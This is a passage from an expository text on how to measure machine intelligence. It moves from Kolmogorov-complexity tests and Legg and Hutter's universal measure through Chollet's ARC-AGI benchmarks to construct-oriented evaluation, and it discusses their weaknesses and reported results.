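If this worked, it would answer all three questions about scope. Every computable problem would belong on the test, and the reason would be that computation isn't specific to any culture or species. The list also wouldn't have to grow when engineers invented a new sense. A robot that detects electric fields would just have another way of receiving information about problems the test already covered.

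### Complexity as the length of a program

The idea starts from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of symbols. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a very short program can print a zero a trillion times. A trillion random digits almost certainly have high complexity, because there is no pattern to exploit and the program has to contain nearly the whole string.

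Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, gives a reason for preferring one answer to a series question over another. Most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Universal Intelligence* that the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k goes from 1 to 4, but its next number is 58. An examiner would mark 58 wrong because "add 2 each time" is a much simpler rule.

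In 1998 Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado used these ideas to build the C-test, a set of series questions graded by complexity. Since the grade comes from the series itself, the test doesn't need a population of machines.

No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every string, so the C-test uses a variant by Leonid Levin that adds the logarithm of a program's running time to the program's length. With logarithms to base 2, a 10-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps counts as 10 + 10 = 20. The designers also excluded any series that had a second explanation almost as simple as the intended one. Published examples range in complexity from 8 to 14, and the table explains five of them.

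| Complexity | Series | Answer | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | a, _, a, z, a, y, a | a | The letter *a* alternates with the series a, z, y |
| 9 | a, d, g, j, _ | m | Go forward three letters each time |
| 10 | a, x, _, v, w, t, u | y | The series a, y, w, u alternates with x, v, t |
| 12 | a, a, z, c, y, e, x, _ | g | The series a, z, y, x alternates with a, c, e, g |
| 13 | a, y, w, _, w, u, w, u, s | y | Each group of three starts two letters further back |

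*Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) reports that people's scores on the C-test correlated highly with their scores on a conventional IQ test, which is a good result for questions that came from computer science rather than psychology. But the short Perl program from 2003 was also good at series questions, and Hernández-Orallo and Dowe concluded from this that the C-test covers at most part of intelligence.

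### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Hutter had a different complaint about the C-test, that the test-taker only watches a pattern and never has to act. They replaced the series with environments, which send observations and rewards to the test-taker, called the agent, and respond to the agent's actions.

One of their examples is a game in which the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins are tossed, and keeps both coins if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the games. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice and change its guess. Chess, mazes and written exams can all take the same form. The agent gets no instructions and has to work out what to do from the rewards, so the tester can also use the method with a subject that doesn't understand language.

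After comparing definitions of intelligence by psychologists, Legg and Hutter summarised the common idea as an agent's ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula for this is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

- **π** is the agent, and **Υ(π)** is its intelligence.
- **μ** is one environment, and **Σ** means that we add up the results for every computable environment.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. This can't exceed 1, so the coin game would need prizes that shrink over time.
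- **K(μ)** is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, in bits.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so a 5-bit environment has a weight of 1/32 and a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024.

The weights can't all be equal because there are infinitely many environments. Giving more weight to simple ones also rewards agents that use Occam's razor, which Legg and Hutter consider an important part of intelligence.

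By this measure, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low because it excels in one complicated environment, which has a tiny weight, and fails almost everywhere else. A crude program that records which actions have paid off and usually repeats the best one would score higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent, would get the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment it might be in and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build it, because its calculations aren't computable.

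Legg and Hutter note that no known law of physics is uncomputable. If physicists ever found a process that no ordinary computer could simulate, researchers could expand the measure's list of problems by basing its definition on a broader model of computation.

### How much simple problems count

The weights make the measure less broad than it looks. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe estimate that about 16 environments with a complexity of 4 or less would have around 95% of the weight, leaving only 5% for all the others, which might be more interesting. An agent that could solve hard problems but was careless with trivial ones would therefore score badly.

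Hibbard's *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2008) questions whether Occam's razor applies to this measure. The razor is a good rule for choosing between answers, but the programs in this measure are the questions. Longer programs can be harder questions, so they arguably deserve more weight. However, when an infinite list of programs has a finite total weight, the most complex programs must get almost none of it.

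Complexity isn't the same as difficulty. An environment could have thousands of complicated rules and still give the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Go has simple rules, but people need years to learn to play it well.

The weighting also weakens the argument that an endless test would defeat a machine made of separate modules. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) studied a version of the measure in which later rewards count for less. They proved that a program could get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score by storing enough of AIXI's first actions in a table and doing anything at all afterwards. The table would be absurdly large but finite. Legg and Hutter accept this kind of consequence, and say they don't care whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic table, as long as it performs well across many environments.

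### The anytime test

Nobody can administer the 2007 measure as it stands. It requires infinitely many environments, each of which can go on forever, and a measure of complexity that no program can calculate. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore designed a test that uses a limited sample. They measure an environment's complexity by the length of its program plus the logarithm of its longest response time, which penalises environments that respond slowly.

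They also impose two conditions on the environments. At every point, the agent's choices must still be able to affect its rewards, which excludes dead ends. And the rewards, which range from −1 to 1, must average zero for an agent that acts at random.

The test adapts to whoever is taking it:

1. Set the complexity level to 1 and the time limit to one microsecond.
2. Choose an environment at about that level that the agent hasn't seen, and let the agent interact with it until the time runs out.
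3. Record the agent's average reward.
4. Multiply the level by 1 + reward/2. At level 10, a reward of 0.6 raises the level to 13, and a reward of −0.4 lowers it to 8.
5. Increase the time limit by half and go back to step 2.

The score is the average of all recorded rewards. The test is called an "anytime test" because a tester can stop whenever convenient and still get an estimate, though a longer test gives a better one. The time limit starts at a microsecond, which is too short for a person to respond, but it reaches about one second after 34 rounds, which take only two seconds in total.

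Changing the level in proportion to the reward prevents a form of cheating. If even a small loss lowered the level by a whole step, an agent could score high in an easy environment, narrowly lose the next one on purpose, and return to the easy level for another high score. Under the proportional rule, it can only get back down by taking large losses, which lower its average.

An agent's speed affects its result, because a slow agent scores zero until the time limit is long enough for it to act. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe suggest a follow-up version that counts steps instead of seconds. An agent that does badly on the timed version and well on the other is probably slow but intelligent.

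These are sensible changes, but the test no longer covers every computable problem. For instance, ordinary draughts doesn't meet the first condition, because a player can reach a position where every move loses. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe note that a designer could change the scoring so that a slow defeat earns more than a quick one.

### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In a language with a built-in command for chess, a chess environment might take only a few symbols, while in most languages it would take pages. For theoretical work, researchers measure complexity using a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and they call the one they choose the reference machine.

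A small example shows how much the choice of machine can matter. Suppose there are only two environments, A and B. On machine 1, the shortest program for A has 2 bits and the shortest for B has 4. On machine 2, these lengths are reversed. Agent 1's expected reward is 0.2 in A and 0.9 in B, and agent 2's is 0.5 in A and 0.1 in B.

| | Weight of A | Weight of B | Agent 1's total | Agent 2's total |
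|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 0.2/4 + 0.9/16 = 0.106 | 0.5/4 + 0.1/16 = 0.131 |
| Machine 2 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 0.2/16 + 0.9/4 = 0.238 | 0.5/16 + 0.1/4 = 0.056 |

Agent 2 has the higher intelligence score on machine 1, but agent 1 scores over four times as high on machine 2. Neither agent has changed, and both machines can run both environments.

The choice of universal machine can greatly change an environment's weight. Mathematicians have proved that switching machines changes a string's Kolmogorov complexity by at most the length of a translator, a program that lets one machine run the other's programs. An extra 30 bits hardly matters when the string is a million bits long, but each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so 30 extra bits divide the weight by about a billion.

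Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that a different reference machine could change how agents rank. An agent that does at least as well as another in every environment, and better in some, will rank higher on any machine. The choice of machine matters when each agent does better than the other in some environments, which is also when people are likely to disagree about which one is more intelligent.

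### Machines that give absurd results

Hibbard showed how to rig the measure in favour of any environment. To favour chess, the designer builds a machine on which the one-bit program "1" runs the chess environment and every other useful program has to begin with 11 zeros. Chess then has half of the maximum possible weight, and all the other environments together have less than a thousandth. The measure becomes almost entirely a test of chess, so Deep Blue would score very well on it.

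Leike and Hutter went further, even though Hutter had helped to create both AIXI and the measure. They start with any policy that a computer can follow, such as doing nothing, and construct a machine that gives a heavy weight to a particular environment. This environment behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward forever once the agent departs from it. An AIXI built on that machine follows the policy unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. While it follows the policy, it can't learn whether departing from it would really end the rewards.

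The same construction leads to three results about intelligence scores:

- If we keep the measure fixed, an AIXI built on a badly chosen machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum.
- If we keep AIXI fixed, some reference machine for the measure gives it a score close to zero, while other agents score close to 1.
- For any computable policy, some reference machine gives it almost the highest score available. On one such machine, an agent that does nothing is nearly as intelligent as possible.

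Leike and Hutter concluded that this kind of intelligence score is "entirely subjective".

Nobody has managed to define which machines are "natural", so a test can't solve this problem by using only those. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they can simulate one another, and found that the calculation has no stable solution. A designer could require a short translator between the test's machine and some standard machine, but Leike and Hutter point out that someone would then have to choose the standard machine.

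### Why equal weights don't help

Hibbard proved that counting all environments equally, which a designer might do to avoid bias, gives every agent exactly the same score, the average of the possible rewards. His proof applies to a finite version of the measure, in which environments have a fixed number of internal states and never return to an earlier state.

For every environment that gives a reward of 1 for an action in some state, there is an otherwise identical environment that gives 0. The agent can't tell the two apart beforehand, and it can't use what it learns because it never returns to that state. A loss in one environment therefore cancels any gain in the other. This is a version of the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that all optimisation methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem.

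A useful test therefore has to favour environments in which the past is some guide to the future. Hibbard proposed writing environments in an ordinary programming language that includes arithmetic, with a minimum and a maximum program length. The minimum prevents a handful of tiny environments from dominating, and the arithmetic makes the environments more like the physical world. This bias is reasonable, but a person would still have to choose and defend it.

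### The defenders' replies

Legg and Hutter correctly reply that the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't apply to their measure, because they don't weight environments equally. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give a more positive defence of favouring simplicity, arguing that this universal bias allows an algorithm to succeed in all interesting problem domains without special knowledge of each one. Their paper is about classifying data, but the argument also applies fairly well to testing intelligence. Intelligence would be no use in a world with no regularities, so it is hard to see why a test should include many such worlds.

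The reference machine is harder to choose, since the preference for simplicity doesn't determine which machine should define "simple". Legg and Hutter suggest limiting the choice to simple machines. They expect switching between these to make little difference to highly intelligent agents, which can cope with many environments anyway. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe add that the choice matters less as a test uses more environments and longer interactions.

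Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural, and proving that some machines give absurd rankings does not show that two sensible machines would rank real systems differently. But a ranking can reverse without an absurd machine. In the example with environments A and B, a difference of two bits was enough. A designer who says the effect is small would have to try several machines and see whether the ranking changes.

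### Twenty people and a learning algorithm

*Comparing humans and AI agents* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues, 2011) was the first real attempt to give people and a machine the same universal test. It used a simplified version of the anytime test that didn't adapt to the subject. The machine was Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table of the estimated reward for each action in each situation. The people were 20 PhD students, researchers and teachers from a university department.

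Each environment was a small network of cells. Two characters, Good and Evil, moved around it in a repeating pattern and left positive and negative rewards in the cells they visited. The subject had to work out which character was Good and then try to follow it. A test had seven environments, each with three to nine cells and 20 to 80 moves. At about four seconds a move, a person needed a little over 20 minutes.

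The researchers designed the screen to avoid giving people unfair clues. The cells were coloured squares and the characters were neutral symbols, so Evil did not appear as a skull and crossbones. A confusing display would have put people at a disadvantage, so the researchers used an upward arrow in a green circle to show a positive reward.

Q-learning scored 0.259 on average and the people scored 0.237, on a scale where acting at random gives 0 and the maximum is 1. The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.506). Both did worse as Good and Evil's patterns became more complex. The correlation between complexity and score was −0.44 for Q-learning and −0.26 for people.

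The experiment favored the algorithm in some ways. The researchers had tried 400 combinations of its two main settings and kept the best, and Good and Evil repeated their moves without reacting to anyone. But people could carry over what they learned from one environment to the next. A sample of 20 people is too small to show that people and the algorithm performed equally well, though it would probably have revealed a large advantage for people.

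The test could tell some programs apart when they had more time. In *Evaluating a reinforcement learning algorithm with a general intelligence test*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2011) let four programs make 10,000 moves each in an eight-cell environment. A random program averaged about 0, and one that moved towards Good whenever Good was in a neighbouring cell stayed below about 0.5. Q-learning slowly reached about 0.63, while a program that could foresee Good's next move reached 0.83. Longer sessions might therefore have helped Q-learning more than the people.

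### Was the test wrong, or the expectation?

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues considered Q-learning not very intelligent, and decided that the test hadn't captured the real difference between it and a university researcher. They argued that a test that works for people and for machines separately might be useless for placing both on one scale. They suspected that the weighting of the environments was to blame, because it makes simple patterns common and rich interaction almost impossible. They wanted more environments in which subjects build on earlier knowledge, interact with others and get a response to their actions.

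Alternatively, the 2011 result could be roughly correct, and people may be less good at arbitrary problems than they think. Legg and Hutter had already wondered in 2007 whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms, because the human brain is quite specialised for information from the human senses. The AI researcher François Chollet later used this specialisation to argue against universal measures.

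It was reasonable for the researchers to reject the result, since a test that rates a small table-filling algorithm as highly as a person is not much use for most purposes. But the universal test was supposed to remove the need to judge what intelligence includes. The researchers rejected the result because they already had an idea of what intelligence includes, and their proposed changes would bring the test closer to that idea.

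### One test for every kind of subject

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues suggested the name "universal psychometrics" for a new discipline that would compare people, other animals and machines on general tasks. Besides a set of environments, it would need an interface for each kind of subject, because the theory describes observations and actions only as abstract symbols. The interface would turn these symbols into coloured squares for a person, numbers for a program, or buttons for a chimpanzee.

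A poor interface can hide a subject's ability. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2013) uses the example of Stephen Hawking, who could apparently hear questions perfectly well but could answer only slowly and with special equipment. With an unfamiliar machine or a dolphin, a tester may not know whether a low score is due to low ability or a poor interface.

Animal psychologists can't explain a task to an ape, so they have long used rewards instead, as the anytime test does. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe suggest giving an ape no fruit for a low reward, one piece for a medium reward and two for a high one, which avoids punishment. But animal psychologists usually write different tests for different species, and even human intelligence tests come in separate versions for children and adults.

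Separate tests are quicker because the tester already knows something about the subject. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe recognise that a test that assumes nothing has to spend time finding out how fast the subject is and what level suits it. In 2010 they didn't know how long their test would need to assess a human or an ape, or whether that would be practical. They also expected many problems in finding one class of environments to suit adults, children, robots, software, chimpanzees and dolphins.

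A specially designed test can also find differences that a random sample would miss. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe cite a 2007 study that gave the same specialised tests to children, chimpanzees and orangutans. The children and chimpanzees were about equally good at handling physical objects, but the children were better at dealing with other individuals. A universal test would hardly ever examine this social ability, because environments that contain intelligent beings are so complex that the chance of drawing one at random is almost zero.

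Hernández-Orallo and Dowe propose deliberately putting other agents into the test environments. They argue that any intelligent animal must have evolved alongside competitors or partners, so social problems are much more common in life than in a random sample of programs. That is a good reason to test social ability in animals. A machine that has only ever proved theorems has no such history, so a tester would need a different reason to test its social ability.

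## Testing the ability to learn something new

A tester who doesn't trust any list of skills could instead measure how efficiently a machine learns a new skill. The choice of skills might then matter less, because each task would only give the machine something to learn. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines this idea formally and presents a set of puzzles that grew into one of the best-known tests in AI.

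### How to buy a skill

A person who plays chess well must have learned it, and can presumably learn other difficult things too. Chollet argued that this inference doesn't work for machines, because developers can give a machine a skill without giving it a general ability to learn. They can build in the knowledge, as IBM's engineers did with Deep Blue, or supply enormous amounts of training data. With enough data from a video game, even a program that only stores past situations and copies the response from the most similar one could master it.

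OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions found within days how to beat it reliably. The system could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters, whereas a strong human player can often use a new character well on the first try. Its victories were therefore little evidence of how well it could learn anything else.

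### What the definition measures

Chollet defines intelligence as a system's "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The definition takes several things into account:

- **Scope** is the set of tasks that count, with a value for each task that reflects how much the tester cares about it.
- **Skill** is how well the system's solution to a task works after training. Chollet attributes skill to the solution, such as a chess program, and intelligence to whatever produced it.
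- **Priors** are the part of the solution that the system already contains before training.
- **Experience** is the relevant information that the system receives during training and that is still new to it.
- **Generalisation difficulty** is the part of the solution that is still missing if we have only the untrained system and the simplest program that does perfectly in training. If that program also works in the test, the difficulty is zero.

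Chollet measures the last three by Kolmogorov complexity, as fractions of the length of the shortest adequate solution. If that solution takes 1,000 bits and the system starts with the equivalent of 200 of them, its priors are 0.2. Each task then contributes

value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience),

and the system's intelligence is the average over all tasks in the scope. The table compares three imaginary systems that reach the same skill on the same task, with value and skill both set to 1.

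| System | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Program written for the task | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The slow learner's experience is above 1 because it needs to see the same information several times, and each repetition counts until it has absorbed the information. The program written for the task performs as well as the others but gets a tenth of the quick learner's credit, because its author did most of the work of solving the task.

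As with Legg and Hutter's measure, nobody can calculate these quantities exactly. Chollet offered the formula as a guide for designing tests and didn't claim it was the one true definition of intelligence. The tester has to choose a scope of tasks and a set of values before the formula gives any result, and Chollet says that preferring one scope to another is subjective.

### Why Chollet chose a human scope

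Chollet himself chose the range of tasks that matter to people. He compared intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and play basketball but couldn't survive on Venus, so human fitness is general only within limits, and so is human thinking. For example, people are very good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point.

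For this reason, Chollet rejected Legg and Hutter's universal measure. He accepted that a very different kind of intelligence could exist and have value, but thought that researchers could meaningfully assess only human-relevant tasks at the time. That is a practical reason to start with human tasks, but it doesn't show that a machine's other abilities are unimportant.

Comparing machines with people also requires some account of what people know without being taught. Chollet took his from core knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology that describes four kinds of innate assumption:

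- **Objects** hold together, continue to exist, and affect one another by contact.
- **Agents** have goals and pursue them efficiently.
- **Small numbers** can stand for groups of things, and we can compare, add and subtract them.
- **Space** has distances, directions, and an inside and outside to things.

In Chollet's view, a fair test should state these assumptions and rely on nothing else. This rules out language, arrows, pictures of cats and games that people may have practised. A machine without the four kinds of knowledge would be at a disadvantage, and one with more built-in knowledge shouldn't take the test. Chollet acknowledged that psychologists hadn't settled exactly what people are born knowing.

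### How one puzzle works

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, contains 1,000 puzzles based on these assumptions. A puzzle typically shows about three pairs of coloured grids, each with an input and an output, followed by an input whose output is missing. In one puzzle, a red object moves until it touches a blue one. A person might solve it like this:

1. Divide the first input grid into objects, one red and one blue.
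2. Compare it with the output. The blue object hasn't moved, and the red one is now next to it.
3. Guess a rule, such as "the red object moves down".
4. Check the other pairs. If the red object moves sideways in one of them, replace the guess with "the red object moves towards the blue one until they touch".
5. Apply the rule to the last input and draw the output from scratch, including the size of the grid and the colour of every cell.

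An answer counts only if every cell is right, and the original rules allowed three attempts. Most puzzles have their own rule, and people wrote most of the puzzles by hand. The designers of the C-test had generated all their puzzles with one program. Chollet avoided this because a developer who figured out how the program worked could solve every puzzle.

### From puzzles to games

In 2019 three people with high IQs solved all the puzzles between them. Machines did much worse. The best entry in a 2020 competition solved about 20% by trying combinations of operations that its designers had written by hand. Scores rose sharply only in 2024, when the best competition entry reached 53.5% and OpenAI's first reasoning models also did well.

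*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes the two later versions. Chollet co-founded the foundation, which now runs the tests. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, kept the grids but required several steps of reasoning, often with rules that interact or symbols whose meaning the test-taker has to work out. People need about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 in the original set.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of simple games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. The first level is easy enough to show how the game works, and in later levels the player has to combine what they have learned.

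The scoring rewards players for using few actions. For each level, the testers divide a human baseline by the number of actions the machine took, then square the result. If the baseline is 10 actions, a machine that takes 20 gets 25% for the level. Later levels count for more. The testers stop a machine once it has used five times the human number of actions. A machine that finished every level just within this limit would score about 4%, so the launch scores of under 1% mean that models failed to finish most levels.

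| Version | Human results | Early AI score | GPT-6.2, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | At least one of three people solved each puzzle | About 20%, best entry in the 2020 competition | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Over 400 people tested the puzzles, and people could solve all of them | 24%, best entry in the 2025 competition | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | At least two of ten people finished each game | 0.1–0.5%, four leading models at launch | 100% |

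The November figures come from ARC Prize's results page. The Foundation also says that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3, but a typical person may not be able to finish every game. The claim allows for up to eight of the ten people who tried a game to have failed. The baseline for each level comes from a middling performer among those who completed it, so people who got stuck don't affect it. Someone who needs one and a half times as many actions as the baseline scores only 44%. A score of 100% is well above what an average person would get, and machines have reached it. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels.

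### What the machine may remember

The 100% score also depended on the software around the model. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a set-up that preserved its reasoning from one move to the next, but 70.3% with the standard set-up, which preserves only the notes a model selects.

OpenAI had complained about this in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, when it could retain its reasoning and compress older material, solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it uses a standard approach, without special settings for each company, to make the comparison fair.

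The choice of set-up can change which model comes first. With the standard set-up, Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 81.2% to 70.3%. On ARC Prize's results page, GPT-6.2 Astra has 100% and Fable 5.2 has 97.7%. A person playing the games can remember what they were thinking a minute ago, which is a good argument for letting a machine do the same. But if each company supplies its own memory system, the test partly measures how good that system is.

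### A better measure or a different one?

ARC-AGI-2 looks like a harder version of the original test. It uses the same format and assumes the same kind of knowledge, and ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes both versions as measures of "passive fluid intelligence". But a puzzle that takes ten times as long may require more memory and patience as well as more reasoning.

ARC-AGI-3 is closer to Chollet's definition than the earlier versions in one respect, because it counts the actions a system takes in a game. The earlier versions only marked answers right or wrong, so a system could get full marks however much effort it needed. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that leading models scored near the human level on ARC-AGI-1 but used roughly 20 to 40 times the cognitive effort. Chollet had already called the original format too limited in 2019 and wanted an interactive test that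 would count how much feedback a system needed before it could reliably solve a problem. Counting actions comes close to that.

But the games also test exploration and the ability to work out a goal, which the grids didn't require. This seems to affect scores. On ARC Prize's results page, GPT-5.6 is slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-2 (92.5% to 90.4%) but far behind on ARC-AGI-3 (7.8% to 30.2%). Some of the ARC-AGI-3 gap may be due to the set-up that OpenAI complained about. Still, it would be hard to predict the second pair of scores from the first.

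ARC-AGI-3 therefore covers a wider construct, so a change in score between versions doesn't show how much a model has changed in the ability the original version tested. The Foundation could investigate this by giving all three versions to the same people. If those people ranked in nearly the same order each time, that would be evidence that the versions measure much the same thing in people, though not necessarily in machines.

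The reason for each revision is a bigger problem. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says every version is meant to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", and the Foundation describes its target as the remaining gap between AI and people. This is useful for finding weaknesses, but it means the testers choose tasks partly because machines fail them. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo warned against this when they compared such tests to CAPTCHAs. The next version is due in early 2027 and, according to Faisal, will test whether machines can invent new ideas. That ability may well deserve a test, but Chollet's definition of learning efficiency doesn't explain why it should come next.

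### Abstraction or shortcuts

Chollet warned in 2019 that his puzzles might have shortcuts. The Foundation now believes that leading models have used one on the first two versions, whether or not their developers intended it. A developer can ask a model to invent similar puzzles, have it solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of these, even a puzzle the model has never seen may closely resemble ones it trained on, in which case its skill comes from the training data rather than from an ability to learn something new.

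A test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think produced good evidence that the model had trained on ARC material. The model received grids of numbers, and the prompt didn't mention ARC or say which colour each number stood for. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, which are the colours ARC uses. This doesn't show that the model needed ARC material to find the answer.

Some systems specialise in the puzzles. Faisal reports that Yi-Chia Chen's entry scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2 in the 2026 competition. Another model, trained from scratch with only 76 million parameters, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. A model that small can't store much knowledge about anything else. Its result fits the objection in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) that the benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence.

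Chollet predicted that a human-level ARC solver would be able to learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations, though he called this highly speculative. The winning programs from 2026 are open source, so researchers can now check whether these programs learn anything besides grid puzzles.

The Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 to make shortcuts harder. It published only 25 of the 135 games and made the others deliberately different. It also checked that the games differed from one another. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

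In an early experiment, researchers built software to help models play three of the public games, then tried it on others. The software raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The software's designers had supplied a strategy that worked for some games, and the model couldn't come up with one for the rest.

Newer models seem to do more of this work themselves. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra described unfamiliar games as compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning moves. Claude Opus 5 translated some games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. A model recalling an answer wouldn't need to do this, so it is fairly strong evidence of abstraction. But a model's written reasoning may not show everything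 that led to its answer, and outsiders can't tell how many similar games its developer used in training.

A more direct check would be to change the rules and see how quickly the model adapts, as in Mitchell's controls. Chollet suggested a version of this in 2019. An independent tester would take a game that a system has mastered, write variants that its developers haven't seen, and measure how much practice the system needs on each.

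### A room with fixed ingredients

In 2012 Bringsjord and John Licato proposed another way to test machines on problems their builders haven't seen. They called it the Piaget-MacGyver Room, after Jean Piaget, who studied how children's reasoning develops, and a television hero who gets out of trouble by improvising with whatever is at hand. The testers tell the engineers what is in the room, but not what the test will be. A machine counts as generally intelligent if and only if it can pass every test that someone could construct from the room's contents.

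Suppose the room contains string, weights and a stopwatch. A tester could ask what makes a pendulum swing faster, a problem that Piaget gave to children. The machine would have to change the length of the string and the weight separately to find out which matters. Another tester could ask it to check whether a shelf is level. Engineers can't easily build in a special arrangement, of the kind Descartes described, for every such request.

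The tests are open, but someone still has to choose what goes in the room. Bringsjord and Licato wanted roughly the items that would be fair to use when testing a typical Western student's stage of development in Piaget's theory. Tests that use only string and weights can't show whether a machine understands a joke, and a musician's choice of items would lead to quite different tests. Whoever chooses the items therefore decides which abilities the tests can measure, even without naming any of them.

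ARC-AGI-3 tests the ability to learn something new using a grid, 16 colours, seven possible actions and a short list of assumptions about the world. The short list is an improvement on a long list of abilities, because a critic can read the assumptions in a minute and object to any of them. But the assumptions are still choices, and they have changed. The 2019 list included small numbers, while the 2026 list has no heading for them and adds gravity, momentum and bouncing.

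The format of ARC-AGI-3 limits the kinds of novelty it can test. Every game has new rules, but all of them are silent, visual and turn-based. A machine might learn such games in fewer moves than a person and still need far more practice to fold a shirt, understand an unfamiliar accent or get along with a new colleague.

The scoring also counts only some of what a machine uses to learn. Chollet's formula divides by priors as well as experience, whereas ARC-AGI-3 counts actions within the game and leaves out what the model learned beforehand. The Foundation relies on the games being so unfamiliar that earlier knowledge won't help much. If that is wrong, a model that has already practised can look like a quick learner. Chollet's 2019 rule that systems with more extensive priors shouldn't take the test would arguably exclude today's language models.

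*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a question-and-answer discussion of Chollet's paper, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence consists only of efficient learning. What a system already knows can matter as much as how fast it learns. A hospital choosing software to read X-rays needs a system that can read them now, however much practice it took to learn.

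## Choosing tests by what they predict

A hospital choosing software to read X-rays wants to know how the software will do on next month's patients. This suggests another way to choose tests: include an ability if measuring it helps explain and predict how a system will do on other tasks. A designer could then justify a test of working memory by showing that knowing a system's working memory makes it easier to tell what the system can do, without having to show that working memory is part of intelligence.

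Under this rule, the designer can also stop adding abilities to the list when another one no longer improves the predictions. A run of bad predictions is a reason to revisit the list.

A total score on a benchmark is a poor basis for such predictions. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, compare it to knowing that a high jumper has cleared 85% of all attempts. Knowing that the athlete can clear two metres is much more useful, because we can compare that with the height of the next bar. In construct-oriented evaluation, the tester similarly infers an AI system's abilities from its results on tasks with known demands, then uses those abilities to predict its results on other tasks.

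### Rating what a task demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, developed a method of this kind, and *Nature* published a revised version in 2026. It has five steps:

1. Write a rubric for each of 18 scales. The rubric describes tasks at each level from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more, with examples.
2. Have a language model, GPT-4o, use the rubrics to rate every question in a large collection.
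3. Give the questions to an AI system and record which ones it gets right.
4. For each scale, find the level at which the system succeeds half the time. This is its ability on that scale, and the 18 abilities form its ability profile.
5. Train a small statistical model on the ratings and the system's results. This predictor can then estimate the system's chance of success on any new question that GPT-4o has rated.

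Eleven of the scales cover abilities such as verbal comprehension and logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two, atypicality and volume, rate how unusual a question is and how long it takes to answer. A 19th rating, unguessability, is the chance that a guess is wrong, which is 75% for a multiple-choice question with four options.

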